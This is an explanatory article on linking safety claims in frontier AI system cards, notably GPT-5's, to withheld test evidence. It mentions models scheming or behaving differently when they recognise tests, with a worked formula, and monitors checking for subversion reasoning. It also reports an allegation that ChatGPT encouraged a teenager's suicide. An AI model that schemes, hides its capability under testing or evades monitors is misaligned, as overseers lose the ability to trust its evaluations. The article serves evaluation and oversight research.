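# Tracing claims to evidence in frontier AI documentation when the test data cannot be released

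## Claims, evidence and why some test data is withheld

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a model to report how it tested the model and what safeguards surround it. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, the card also includes safety claims about what the model can do, what it cannot do, or what the safeguards stop it from doing. Many of these claims concern biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and they rest on evaluations, which are tests of the model's abilities in those fields. A reader who doubts a claim would ordinarily ask to see the test, but the developer often withholds it because the material is dual-use (useful for legitimate work and for causing serious harm), and publishing the questions and answers could help someone cause that harm.

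A claim may be true even if nobody outside the company has seen the evidence for it, but the reader has less basis for judging it. How much less depends on which facts the developer withholds, and this currently varies a good deal. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), system cards can give little detail on how the developer reached its results, and no common standard governs what evaluators put in their reports.

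The system card descends from the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). Their card ran to one or two pages and had nine sections, including intended use, metrics and evaluation data. They gave two examples, one for a detector of smiles in photographs and one for a detector of toxic comments. In February 2022, Meta objected that a card for a single model misses how several models and other software work together in a product. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced a pilot card for Instagram's feed ranking, and *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) set out the general proposal. A footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (March 2023) credits the ideas of model cards and system cards, and explains that the document often covers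 the whole system, including usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. Developers now use "system card", "model card" and "model report" for much the same thing.

Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to use evaluation datasets that third parties could obtain, so that a doubtful reader could rerun the test. They also conceded that a card's accuracy depends on the honesty of the people who write it, and recommended outside audits alongside it. Frontier system cards still depend on that honesty, but their evaluations of dangerous capabilities mostly no longer use public data.

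### The evidence chain

A five-step evidence chain links a claim in a system card to the test data behind it. The claim is the first step, and the second is the interpretation, the reasoning that turns a score into that claim. The third step is the score itself. The fourth is the test run, one occasion on which a particular model in a particular set-up answered the questions. The last is the test data, which includes the developer's questions, the answer key and transcripts of what the model wrote. Engineers in older safety-critical industries draw similar chains as argument diagrams.

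A trace link is a recorded connection that lets someone move down this chain from a claim to its evidence, or back up. The upward direction is easy to forget, but a developer that discovers a wrong answer in its answer key needs it to find which published claims to correct.

What a link must record is fairly settled, at least on paper. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard of 28 items that a model report should disclose about each chemical or biological benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. The most important items, in order along the chain, are as follows.

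| Link | What it has to record |
|---|---|
| Claim to interpretation | The capability and the threat in question; which tests the claim rests on, and how heavily |
| Interpretation to score | The threshold, the reason for it, and whether the developer fixed it before or after the run; the score with its uncertainty |
| Score to test run | The exact model version; the safeguards active; the elicitation; the grader; the number of runs, and whether the score is their average or their best |
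| Test run to test data | The number of questions, including any left out; the answer format; who wrote the answer key and who checked it |

Most of the problems are in the third row. Elicitation means the prompts, tools and settings that a tester uses to get a model's best performance. McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Davidson and others that individual elicitation techniques can raise a model's benchmark results to rival those of a significantly larger model. Without a record of the elicitation, a low score could be due to a weak model or to poor elicitation. Testers also need enough time. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release. Under the standard that SecureBio was reporting against, testers often need 20 business days or more.

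Safeguards also distort scores, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may refuse test questions it could have answered. Its score then understates what the model can do for an attacker who gets around the refusals.

### One test of 48 questions

An invented example shows how useful each link is. Its size and threshold come from sample passages that McCaslin and colleagues wrote to illustrate their standard, and its result is made up.

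A developer wants to know whether its model can give expert-level help with laboratory troubleshooting. It has a biology test of 48 questions, each worth one point. Before running the test, it sets a rule-out threshold, which is a score below which it will conclude that the dangerous capability is absent. It chooses 60%, which is what science undergraduates score. If the model scores 60% or more, the developer has to keep looking, because that score does not prove that the capability is present.

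The model answers 29 questions correctly, which is 60.4%. So the developer writes in its system card that it cannot rule the capability out.

With 28 correct answers the score would have been 58.3% and the developer would have written the opposite. One question decides the claim. The usual formula for a 95% interval shows how little weight one question should bear. With *p* for the share of correct answers and *n* for the number of questions, it gives:

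*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 0.604 ± 1.96 × √(0.604 × 0.396/48) = 0.604 ± 0.138

That is roughly 47% to 74%. The formula applies if the 48 questions are roughly a random draw from a large pool of similar ones. A model that can answer 70% of that pool would fall below the threshold on about 6% of such tests, and a model that can answer only half of it would reach the threshold on about 10%. A reader could reasonably accept the developer's caution or object that 48 questions are too few to support a conclusion in either direction, but needs all these figures to do either.

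Suppose the developer now withholds the questions. The reader can no longer judge whether the questions require troubleshooting or textbook recall, or whether the answer key is right. The margin is so thin that one faulty question could change the result. If a question the model got right were removed, the score would become 28 out of 47, or 59.6%, and the capability would count as ruled out. Refusals also become harder to spot. A model that declined 20 questions and answered the other 28 correctly would score 58.3%, and the reader would need the transcripts or a stated count of refusals to tell that the model was strong but had refused to answer. The developer can partly make up for this by printing a sample question with the sensitive words removed. McCaslin and colleagues ask for such a sample and a statement of whether it is typical of the rest.

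If the card also omits the number of questions, its 60.4% could mean 29 out of 48 or 290 out of 480. The interval would be much narrower on the longer test, at about 56% to 65%. If each question was worth one point and the score came from a single run, a reader can work out that the test had at least 48 questions, but can't work out the maximum.

If the developer also withholds the exact score and writes only that the model "exceeded the 60% threshold", the reader cannot tell whether it gave 29 correct answers or 48. They therefore cannot see how far the model exceeded the threshold or compare it with its predecessor.

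Once the developer withholds the threshold as well, the only statement left is that an internal biology test did not allow the developer to rule out the capability, and readers must take the developer's word for all the evidence behind it. If the developer had picked a threshold of 65% instead of 60%, the same 29 answers would have supported the claim that the capability was absent, and a reader who knows neither number could not object to either version. This is also why McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state whether they set the threshold before or after the run.

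### Reasons for withholding

The term developers use most readily is "information hazard". *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk arising from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. This definition is very broad. Bostrom's catalogue includes embarrassment and a rival obtaining a firm's intellectual property, so almost any omission from a system card could count as avoiding an information hazard in his sense.

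The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses the term more narrowly. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) warns that a report on a biology test could increase the risk under study by raising awareness of how someone might misuse AI. The Forum groups "information and attention hazards" together. It is better to separate them from each other and from a developer's other possible reasons for withholding material, because each reason justifies withholding different things.

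In the narrow sense, an information hazard is content that may itself teach something dangerous, such as a question, a correct answer or a transcript. This is the strongest reason for secrecy, and it does not expire on its own. It applies to the raw material at the bottom of the evidence chain and to very little above it.

An attention hazard can exist even when every fact is already public. Bostrom points out that someone looking for a way to do harm has a vast number of possibilities to search, and that experts who discuss the most potent ones shorten the search. For this reason, a developer might guard its list of feared scenarios more closely than its test questions. The Forum applies similar reasoning to results, and advises against drawing undue attention to a model that is both unusually good at producing harmful information and poorly safeguarded. But Bostrom also warns that clumsy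 suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable.

Contamination is a reason to withhold test data even when the data isn't dangerous. Developers train models on text gathered from the web, so a published test can end up in the training data of later models. Those models may then reproduce the answers from memory, in which case their scores no longer measure ability. Examination boards keep papers secret before an exam for the same reason, and in both cases the need for secrecy ends when the test is no longer used. The risk of contamination justifies withholding the wording of the questions and answers, but not the number of them.

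Trade secrets are also a legitimate concern, but keeping them protects the company rather than the public. They may cover elicitation methods, or a private benchmark bought from a supplier. A confidentiality agreement is usually enough to let an outsider look. But developers tend not to separate this reason from safety. *OpenAI: GPT-4*, a transparency scorecard from Stanford's research centre CRFM, quotes OpenAI declining to describe how it built GPT-4's dataset, among other things, because of "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". A reader cannot tell which of the two reasons was decisive. The Frontier Model Forum similarly cites misuse, proprietary concerns and attention hazards together as grounds for keeping training data private.

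A developer may also withhold test data out of embarrassment, because the result was bad, the test was shoddy, or the developer moved the threshold after seeing the score. This is not a legitimate reason and no developer will give it, but cases from other industries show that it is a real one. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, and that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. Readers of a system card cannot tell from a redaction (a passage removed from the public version of a document, with the full version kept) whether the developer made it out of caution or embarrassment.

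A reader can still ask whether the stated reason for withholding information fits the missing fact. Nobody could learn biology or get closer to building a weapon from the number 48. Publishing it could not contaminate a training set and would give a competitor almost no advantage. Much the same is true of the type of grader and the date on which the developer fixed the threshold. When a card omits facts like these, hazard is a poor explanation. Haste is a better one, though embarrassment is also possible.

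The Forum's own guidelines, which sort information into three tiers, mostly support this. The public tier includes the general method, accuracy on benchmarks, the study's limitations (including statistical power) and one example question from each benchmark with hazardous details removed. The second tier, for trusted networks such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers, includes full threat models, detailed methods and most of the details of elicitation. The third tier limits private datasets and specific vulnerabilities to the parties who need them for a decision. Access therefore becomes more restricted towards the bottom of the evidence chain.

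People disagree about the middle of the chain. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted elicitation details made public, but there was no consensus, so the Forum put them in the second tier. It also reserves detailed "risk interpretation of evaluation results" for trusted networks, and that could well include a rule-out threshold. McCaslin and colleagues want the threshold in the public report. Their case seems stronger here, because the 48-question result means little without it. The Forum's guidelines, which it calls preliminary, also reflect the thinking of the firms that would have to do the disclosing. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues for leaning toward disclosure because the science of evaluation is young, testing before release sometimes happens under severe time pressure, and a wider pool of reviewers could improve the methods.

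The Forum adds that how much a developer discloses may depend on the result. Some experts hold that a claim of inability, meaning that the model lacks a capability, calls for more openness than usual, because outsiders need to check it and the finding reveals little harmful detail. If the model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer may keep most of the potentially harmful detail private and publish little beyond an overall risk level. In the invented example, the developer would publish the fuller account for 28 correct answers and the shorter one for 29. This is reasonable, but it means that the public learns most about the least worrying models, and that a sudden drop in detail is a hint about the score.

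### Four questions about any result

"Can this claim be checked?" is too broad a question to be useful, because it contains at least four narrower ones, and a method that answers one of them may leave the rest unanswered.

Developers may test an earlier snapshot of a model than the one they release, because training often continues until shortly before launch. The *GPT-4 System Card* explicitly distinguishes "GPT-4-early", a version with minimal safeguards, from "GPT-4-launch". Testing a version without safeguards does not always show the upper limit of what a model can do. McCaslin and colleagues note that on two chemical and biological tests of OpenAI's o1 model, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without. They therefore ask developers to name the version behind each result and, where it differs from the released one, to estimate the gap in capability.

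Scores are comparable only if the test has not changed. For its o3 model, OpenAI took ProtocolQA, a published benchmark on laboratory protocols, and made its multiple-choice questions open-ended so that the test would be harder and more realistic. This was arguably an improvement, but it meant that o3's score could not be directly compared with older scores on the original test. McCaslin and colleagues could point out the change because OpenAI had disclosed it. If a test is secret, outsiders would not notice a change from 48 questions to 47 unless the developer had published a commitment, a short value computed from the secret file that makes later changes to the file detectable.

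A correct score depends on the grading and the choice of statistic as well as the arithmetic. Open-ended answers need a grader, and developers increasingly use another AI model. Research that McCaslin and colleagues cite found that such graders recognise answers from their own model family and mark them more generously. The choice of statistic matters because the best of five attempts will usually score higher than the average of the five. An independent body that has seen the withheld answers can vouch for the grading in a signed third-party statement.

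The fourth question is whether the test measures what the claim says. It is the hardest of the four to answer, and withholding the test questions affects it most, because an expert has to judge their content. Performance on multiple-choice tests may correlate poorly with performance on open-ended ones, and neither is the same as helping a person at a laboratory bench. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to be sure results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. The 48-question result could pass the first three checks, with the right model, an untouched test and flawless grading, and still be no evidence of skill at laboratory troubleshooting if the questions can be answered from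 memory. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that their standard does not settle this question, since a developer can comply with it in full while reporting a badly flawed evaluation, provided that it discloses enough for an outsider to see the flaws.

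## The GPT-5 system card and its 74 claims

The 48-question example had one claim and one test. A real system card contains dozens of claims, and the reader usually has to work out which evidence supports each one. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, runs to about 60 pages and mainly covers two models, gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues (2026) listed every claim they could find in the card, 74 in total. They then inferred what OpenAI must have required of the system for each claim to matter, which gave them 22 implicit requirements.

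They count as a claim any statement about what a system or model can or cannot do, or about a "threat that was mitigated". In their example, the threat is that the model leaks personal information, OpenAI's effort to prevent it is better data filtering, and the outcome is a better result than earlier models had. Two annotators, one with a background in AI safety and the other in machine learning, collected the claims. They settled the list with a third expert, who works on requirements and safety-critical systems, in about ten hours of meetings over three weeks. The annotators then drafted requirements from the claims, and the group merged similar ones.

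The annotators had to decide what some words meant. In the card, OpenAI uses "deception" for a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. A biased model can be unfair without misrepresenting anything, so the annotators did not link the card's bias result to the requirement on deception, though they might have under a looser definition.

### Toulmin's parts of an argument

Khuu and colleagues used the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument to show how the claims depend on each other. In Toulmin's terms, a claim rests on grounds, the facts offered to support it, and on a warrant, the general rule that connects those facts to the claim. Suppose the model in the 48-question example had given 28 correct answers. The developer would claim that the model cannot give expert-level help with laboratory troubleshooting, and the 28 answers would be the grounds. The warrant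 would be that a model scoring below science undergraduates on this test cannot give such help. A reader can accept the grounds and still reject the warrant. In the evidence chain, the warrant is part of the interpretation.

A justification diagram, which Thomas Polacsek introduced in 2016, has a conclusion at the top, evidence at the bottom and a strategy in between. The smallest one in the study, for the fairness requirement, has the conclusion "GPT-5 is fair", the strategy "Benchmarking model biases" and one piece of evidence, the model's result on BBQ, a published test of social bias in question answering. Without that evidence, the strategy has no support and nobody can reach the conclusion.

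The strategy box takes the place of the warrant, but here it only names a method, without explaining why a good BBQ score should mean that a model is fair. There are reasons to doubt that it does. Khuu and colleagues cite work by Jin and others, who found that BBQ needed additional questions to capture biases specific to Korean culture. The drawing at least clearly shows that the whole conclusion depends on one benchmark.

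### The chemical and biological requirement

The largest requirement is that GPT-5 should show "little to no" chemical or biological capability and perform no better in this area than earlier models. Twenty-nine claims support it, and 23 of those support nothing else. The study gives their share as "nearly 38%" of all claims, but 29 of 74 is 39%. (Twenty-eight claims would be 37.8%.)

The outline below simplifies the diagram for this requirement. "Withheld" marks where the next step down would be questions, answers, grading code or transcripts that a developer keeps private.

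- Conclusion: GPT-5 has little to no chemical or biological capability.
  - Its chemical capability is acceptable.
    - Evidence: the result of one assessment against a threshold. Test data: withheld.
    - Further support: the safeguards, as below.
  - Its biological capability is acceptable.
    - Evidence: material from three strategies about "bio uplift", the extra help a model gives someone working in biology. It includes a separate model for trusted expert users, a taxonomy of risks, and statements about detecting risky requests. Any test data: withheld.
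    - Further support: the safeguards, as below.
  - Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get harmful behaviour out of a model) indicates limited capability.
    - Evidence: findings from the testers. Transcripts: withheld.
  - The safeguards are in place and effective.
    - Evidence: about half of all the evidence for the requirement. Attack transcripts: withheld.

The diagram ends at reported results, the third step of the evidence chain, and leaves out the test run and the test data. A branch that ends in a BBQ score therefore looks the same as one that ends in a score on a secret biology test, although anyone can look up the BBQ questions. Khuu and colleagues note that much of the sensitive benchmark content and the evaluation code is confidential, but their notation has no symbol for this. A symbol would be easy to add, and would be more useful if it also showed whether an outside body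 had seen the hidden material.

Drawing the argument revealed a difference between chemistry and biology that is hard to see in the text. OpenAI discusses them under one heading, which suggests that the evidence for each is about equally good. When the researchers separated them, chemistry had one threshold assessment plus the safeguards, while biology had the safeguards and three other strategies. The argument about chemical weapons therefore depends more on the safeguards. Khuu and colleagues conclude from this that a safeguard failure "would likely result in irreparable damage", which goes further than the diagram supports. A failure would remove about half of the evidence for the chemical weapons argument, and the harm would depend on what the model could do without safeguards.

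The safeguards also don't fit the requirement very well, because they can stop a capability from reaching a user but don't remove it from the model. If OpenAI had been confident that GPT-5 had little chemical or biological capability, it would hardly have needed to base half of its argument on safeguards. OpenAI's actual position may have been closer to the claim that the safeguards keep dangerous help away from people who would misuse it. A reader would check that claim differently, by asking how hard the testers tried to get around the safeguards and how often they succeeded.

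Some of the missing details have little to do with hazard. In the card's section on the TroubleshootingBench benchmark, OpenAI mentions a campaign with "12 independent PhD experts" but does not name them. There may be good reasons for this, such as the experts' safety or privacy, but Khuu and colleagues object that OpenAI did not give any.

### The gaps

The card gives no evidence that OpenAI had met one requirement, which concerns "ongoing research and evaluation" of conversations that may indicate emotional dependency or distress. The study's tally links three claims to this requirement, but they describe work that OpenAI intended to do, and no result in the card shows that it had done any. A requirement can therefore have several claims in the tally and still have no evidence. The subject was serious. In the same month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued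 OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI acknowledged that its systems had not always "behave[d] as intended in sensitive situations".

Two requirements, fairness and support for many languages, have one claim each. A single claim may be enough if the test behind it is good. It is hard to tell whether the fairness claim is enough, because OpenAI reports the BBQ results without defining fairness.

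Three other requirements, on chemical and biological capability, cyberattacks and self-improvement, can be understood only with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for the most serious risks. They refer to categories in that document. OpenAI also defines "severe harm" there, for instance, as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A reader who has only the card can see a result but not the standard that OpenAI applied to it. In May 2026 OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework, which covers model reporting among other things and keeps the earlier framework as the foundation. Cross-references avoid repetition, but to be useful they should name the version and the passage.

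Nine of the study's 22 requirements compare GPT-5's performance with that of "previous models", which leaves a further gap that the study's discussion does not dwell on. A reader needs the earlier models' scores too, from the same test under the same conditions. These requirements also set no absolute level of safety. A model could meet a requirement on false statements by producing slightly fewer than its predecessor, however many the predecessor produced.

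Many of the claims also support more than one requirement. Seven of them support the same eight requirements, and Khuu and colleagues calculate that a change to one claim could affect as many as ten. A developer that found a fault in one safeguard test would need upward trace links to tell which requirements it affected.

### How far to trust the reconstruction

This study covers one card from one company, and its authors say that their results do not extend to others. Their earlier, preliminary work on cards for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemma 3n had broadly similar results. That is weak evidence that the problems occur elsewhere, but it can't show how common any particular gap is.

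The inferred requirements are the weaker part of the study. One of them is that GPT-5 "shall maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope". OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a potentially dangerous capability with a threshold, so a requirement to maximise it looks like a misreading. The annotators did not interview the people who wrote the card, though they recommend that someone do so. Until that happens, it would be unfair to say that OpenAI failed to meet 22 requirements, since the company might not recognise all of them.

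The count of 74 is more reliable, but it depends on where one claim ends and the next begins. Another team might split a paragraph into four claims where this one found two, which would change the 39% figure. The researchers resolved their disagreements in meetings and do not report how often they disagreed. They published the list with each claim linked to its passage in the card, so anyone can check their reading. Three specialists took several weeks to produce those links, which OpenAI could have recorded with far less work while writing the card.

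### Safety cases

In some older safety-critical industries, the company that builds a system must also write a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that frontier developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and proposes safety cases as one way to do this. Anthropic has published sketches of possible safety cases, but warns that a full one could easily be hundreds of pages long and that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably out of reach. The aim is an argument that someone else can check, ideally ending in a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

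Engineers mostly draw safety cases in one of two notations. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), goals are statements to be shown true, strategies break them into smaller goals, and solutions are the items of evidence at the bottom. Extra boxes record assumptions and context, such as the exact version of the system. The claims-arguments-evidence notation has fewer symbols, and authors use the argument box between a claim and its evidence to explain why the evidence supports the claim. The terms in the two notations correspond roughly as follows.

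| Scheme | What the author asserts | What connects it to the evidence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toulmin | Claim | Warrant | Grounds |
| Justification diagram | Conclusion | Strategy | Evidence |
| Goal Structuring Notation | Goal | Strategy, with any justification | Solution |
| Claims-arguments-evidence | Claim | Argument | Evidence |

GSN has two features that would have helped with the GPT-5 card. A small diamond under a goal means the author has not yet developed the support for it. OpenAI could have put one under its plans for research on emotional dependency, and readers would have known at once that there was no result to look for. GSN also lets an author move part of the argument into a separate module and refer to it from the main diagram. A developer could put the withheld biology evidence in such a module. The public would still see which conclusion the evidence supports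 and how much else depends on it, and an approved reviewer could open the module.

Both notations give a critic a specific box to object to, but neither ensures that the argument is sound. An author can draw a neat box around a bad warrant, as the fairness diagram shows.

### A registry of claims

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) proposes a lighter alternative to a full safety case: a registry in which every claim in a system card has its own identifier. Each entry would link the claim to the property under test, the scoring function, the contexts in which the developer measured it, the available layers of evidence and a status that limits how far readers may rely on the claim. A later audit could then change the status of one claim without anyone rewriting the card.

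The status allows for models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues measure the difference as

ED = *P*ₜ − *P*ᵈ

where *P*ₜ is the rate of some behaviour in test-like conditions and *P*ᵈ is its rate in conditions like ordinary use. In their worked example, a model schemes (covertly works against its instructions) in 5% of test cases, and the developer claims that the rate in ordinary use is at most 10%. Suppose other evidence suggests that testing suppresses the behaviour by 20 percentage points, so that ED = −0.20. Then

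*P*ᵈ = *P*ₜ − ED = 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25

and the claim is false, although the test result was comfortably inside the limit. Running the same test more often would not reveal this. A model that always shows a behaviour in tests and never in ordinary use has the same average, over an equal mix of the two, as a model that shows it half the time in both.

A claim can therefore have one of four statuses. It is stable if it remains true despite the difference between the test and ordinary use, as a claim that a model managed something at least once in a test usually does. It is degraded if the result is still informative about ordinary use but does not support an exact figure. It is inverted if the evidence suggests that the opposite may hold in ordinary use, as in the scheming example, and the developer should then withdraw it as a claim about deployment. It is undetermined if nobody can estimate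 the difference.

The evidence layers record how an auditor could tell whether a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. The auditor can compare behaviour across the two conditions, check whether the model remarks that it is being tested, examine its internal representations for signs of recognition, or remove cues that suggest a test and see whether behaviour changes. Examining internal representations usually requires the developer's cooperation.

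For the version of the 48-question example with 28 correct answers, an entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | BIO-07 |
| Claim, word for word | The model cannot give expert-level help with laboratory troubleshooting |
| Property and scoring function | Share of questions answered correctly, one point each |
| Form of the claim | Threshold: below 60%, where lower is safer |
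| Model version | The exact snapshot tested |
| Contexts | Test prompts only; no comparison with ordinary use |
| Evidence layers | Transcripts searched for remarks about being tested |
| Status | Undetermined |

A developer could publish every field and still withhold all 48 questions. The entry for the emotional-dependency requirement would leave the scoring function blank, which is much harder to overlook than a vague sentence on page 40. The lower links, which connect the score to a particular run, require a more detailed record of each result.

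The status field would be less informative for withheld tests. To estimate ED, an auditor has to rerun the same tasks in more natural conditions, which an outsider cannot do without the questions. Most claims that rest on secret biology tests would therefore be marked undetermined until the developer gave someone access. That status would accurately describe what the public knows, though developers may be reluctant to publish it.

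Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in their method. If the developer alone decides what counts as ordinary use, the audit will tend to support whatever claims the developer already wanted to make. A company could also reword its claims until they qualify for a better status, so an audit report should print the original claim beside the restricted one. So far they have applied the method only to incidents that developers had already made public, and no developer has yet used it from the start of an evaluation.

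### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI has moved toward writing arguments of this kind, though for a different purpose. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post of 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results). Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that safety cases for AI could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

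*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), an article by Bu Shuqing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. After the training team completes its safety case, another staff member looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk. The team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. A dissenting report is a good way to test warrants because its author's job is to accept the evidence and ask whether the conclusion follows.

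The guidelines also protect the raw records behind a claim. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommended keeping transcripts of its agents' activity in write-once storage, so that nobody can alter them, by accident or otherwise. An investigator could then trace a claim about a training run back to what the model did. According to the same article, the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and not to deployment, which is the main subject of a system card.

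They also serve a different audience. In Bu's account, internal oversight bodies can read the safety case, and auditors get enough access to verify it. The public disclosures come after investigations of serious incidents. So an approved third party might be able to trace claims to evidence, but an ordinary reader would still depend on the system card.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), thought full implementation would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice. He did not think all the items together would make a sufficient safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and one of his worries was the habit of enumerating risks. The same worry applies to claim tracing, because a registry or diagram can reveal that a listed claim lacks evidence but not that the developer forgot to list a danger.

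In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reported that by November it had introduced the safety cases it had previously only aspired to, and that a model now needs a safety review before it can move from research to internal use and from there to the public. Two days before that report, it had signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims the parties set down in advance, including that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions. Mowshowitz also argues that the arrangement falls short of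 the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

These four claims are easier to trace than anything in the GPT-5 card because someone wrote them down before the assessors began looking for evidence, but they concern a model's loyalty rather than its knowledge of biology or chemistry. It is also still unclear whether OpenAI's later system cards link claims to evidence more explicitly. Khuu and colleagues list the cards for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex at 5, 27 and 31 pages, but did not trace the claims in any of them.

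## Evaluation Cards and the path from a score to a test run

A registry entry such as BIO-07 ties a claim to a score, but a reader who wants to check the score also needs to know which test run produced it. Published scores rarely make this clear, because a leaderboard or system card usually gives only a model, a benchmark and a number, and several tests may share the benchmark's name. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the name with a five-level path, and an accompanying public website applies this path to about 100,000 results. The paper's example is the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

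| Level | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks that measure the same thing or share a method | MATH |
| Composite | A named collection that presents several benchmarks together, if there is one | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One dataset with one scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

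A reader who follows the path can see that 0.994 is the accuracy on one part of MATH-500, and that the number comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, not from OpenAI.

The path does not resolve every discrepancy between scores. In an appendix, Reuel and colleagues give Artificial Analysis's MATH-500 score for GPT-5 as 98.9% and do not reconcile it with the 0.994. One figure may be for the split and the other for the whole benchmark, or they may belong to two settings of GPT-5. The path would not reveal a difference in settings, because its levels do not include the model's version and settings. Another source, LLM Stats, gives 84.7%.

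The website also has to recognise when two sources use different names for the same thing. When the researchers checked samples of 200 names by hand, the matching was right for 98.3% of models and 86.7% of metrics, but only 77.4% of benchmarks. A wrong match can make results from two different tests look like conflicting results on one test. A developer could prevent such errors by giving each of its tests a fixed identifier, which would work equally well for secret and public tests.

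### The run record

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the shared format and public database that supply the details of each run. Each record covers one run and has blocks for the source of the result, the model, the settings and the scores, with an optional link to data on individual questions. The settings matter because they can change the score. Evaluators have reported both 63.7 and 48.8 for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, because they used different testing software. The database keeps both as valid records.

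Every record has a unique identifier, and nobody may edit the record after the database accepts it. Under the project's proposed rules, a correction is a new record, and the old record stays in place and points to its replacement. This provides an upward trace link if the developer's system card cites the record's identifier.

A companion file holds the data on individual questions, which can include each prompt, the model's response, the correct answer and the score. To show the file's value, Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 public benchmarks and compared the results with the official ones, question by question. On one benchmark, the two runs had used different questions despite following the same procedure, because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows. On another, a model's official score was zero because its recorded answers were empty. Neither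 cause was visible in the headline scores. If a test is secret, only someone with access to the companion file can find faults like these.

Developers do not have to write the records by hand. Inspect, testing software from the UK AI Security Institute, automatically logs the task, dataset, model, package versions, settings, start time and a trace of each question. A converter puts the facts about the run in the main record and the traces in the companion file. This is close to the division a withheld test needs, but the converter can also copy the prompt template and the grader's instructions into the main record. A developer would have to check both for sensitive wording before publishing that record.

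### The four signals

Reuel and colleagues compute four signals from these records and from descriptions of the benchmarks.

**Reproducibility** concerns the settings that someone would need to rerun the test. For an ordinary test there are two: the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, and the maximum length of a response. For agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task over many steps with tools, the software around the model, the plan and the limits on the run are also necessary. With *f* equal to 1 for a setting that is present and 0 for one that is missing, the gap on an ordinary test is

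*G* = 1 − *f*₁ × *f*₂

so one missing setting is enough to produce a warning. These are minimal requirements. The random seed and the hardware can also affect a result, and the signal ignores them.

**Completeness** applies to a benchmark, and is the average over 28 fields:

*C* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₂₈)/28

Each *s* is 1 for a full field and 0 for an empty one, or a fraction if the field has several parts. The fields include the benchmark's goal, its size, its known limitations and how its creators annotated the data.

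**Provenance** covers who reported the score (the developer, an outsider or both together) and whether anyone else has reported it. The website also shows risk categories that an automated tool has assigned to the benchmark.

**Comparability** requires at least two reports of the same model on the same benchmark and metric. The website flags them if

(highest score − lowest score)/(length of the scale) > 0.05

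The threshold is the same for every test and does not account for chance. On a test of 48 questions, a difference of three answers is 6.25 percentage points and would trigger the flag.

The website lists what is missing but gives no grades. For non-specialists, it describes a missing setting in a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

### What the audit found

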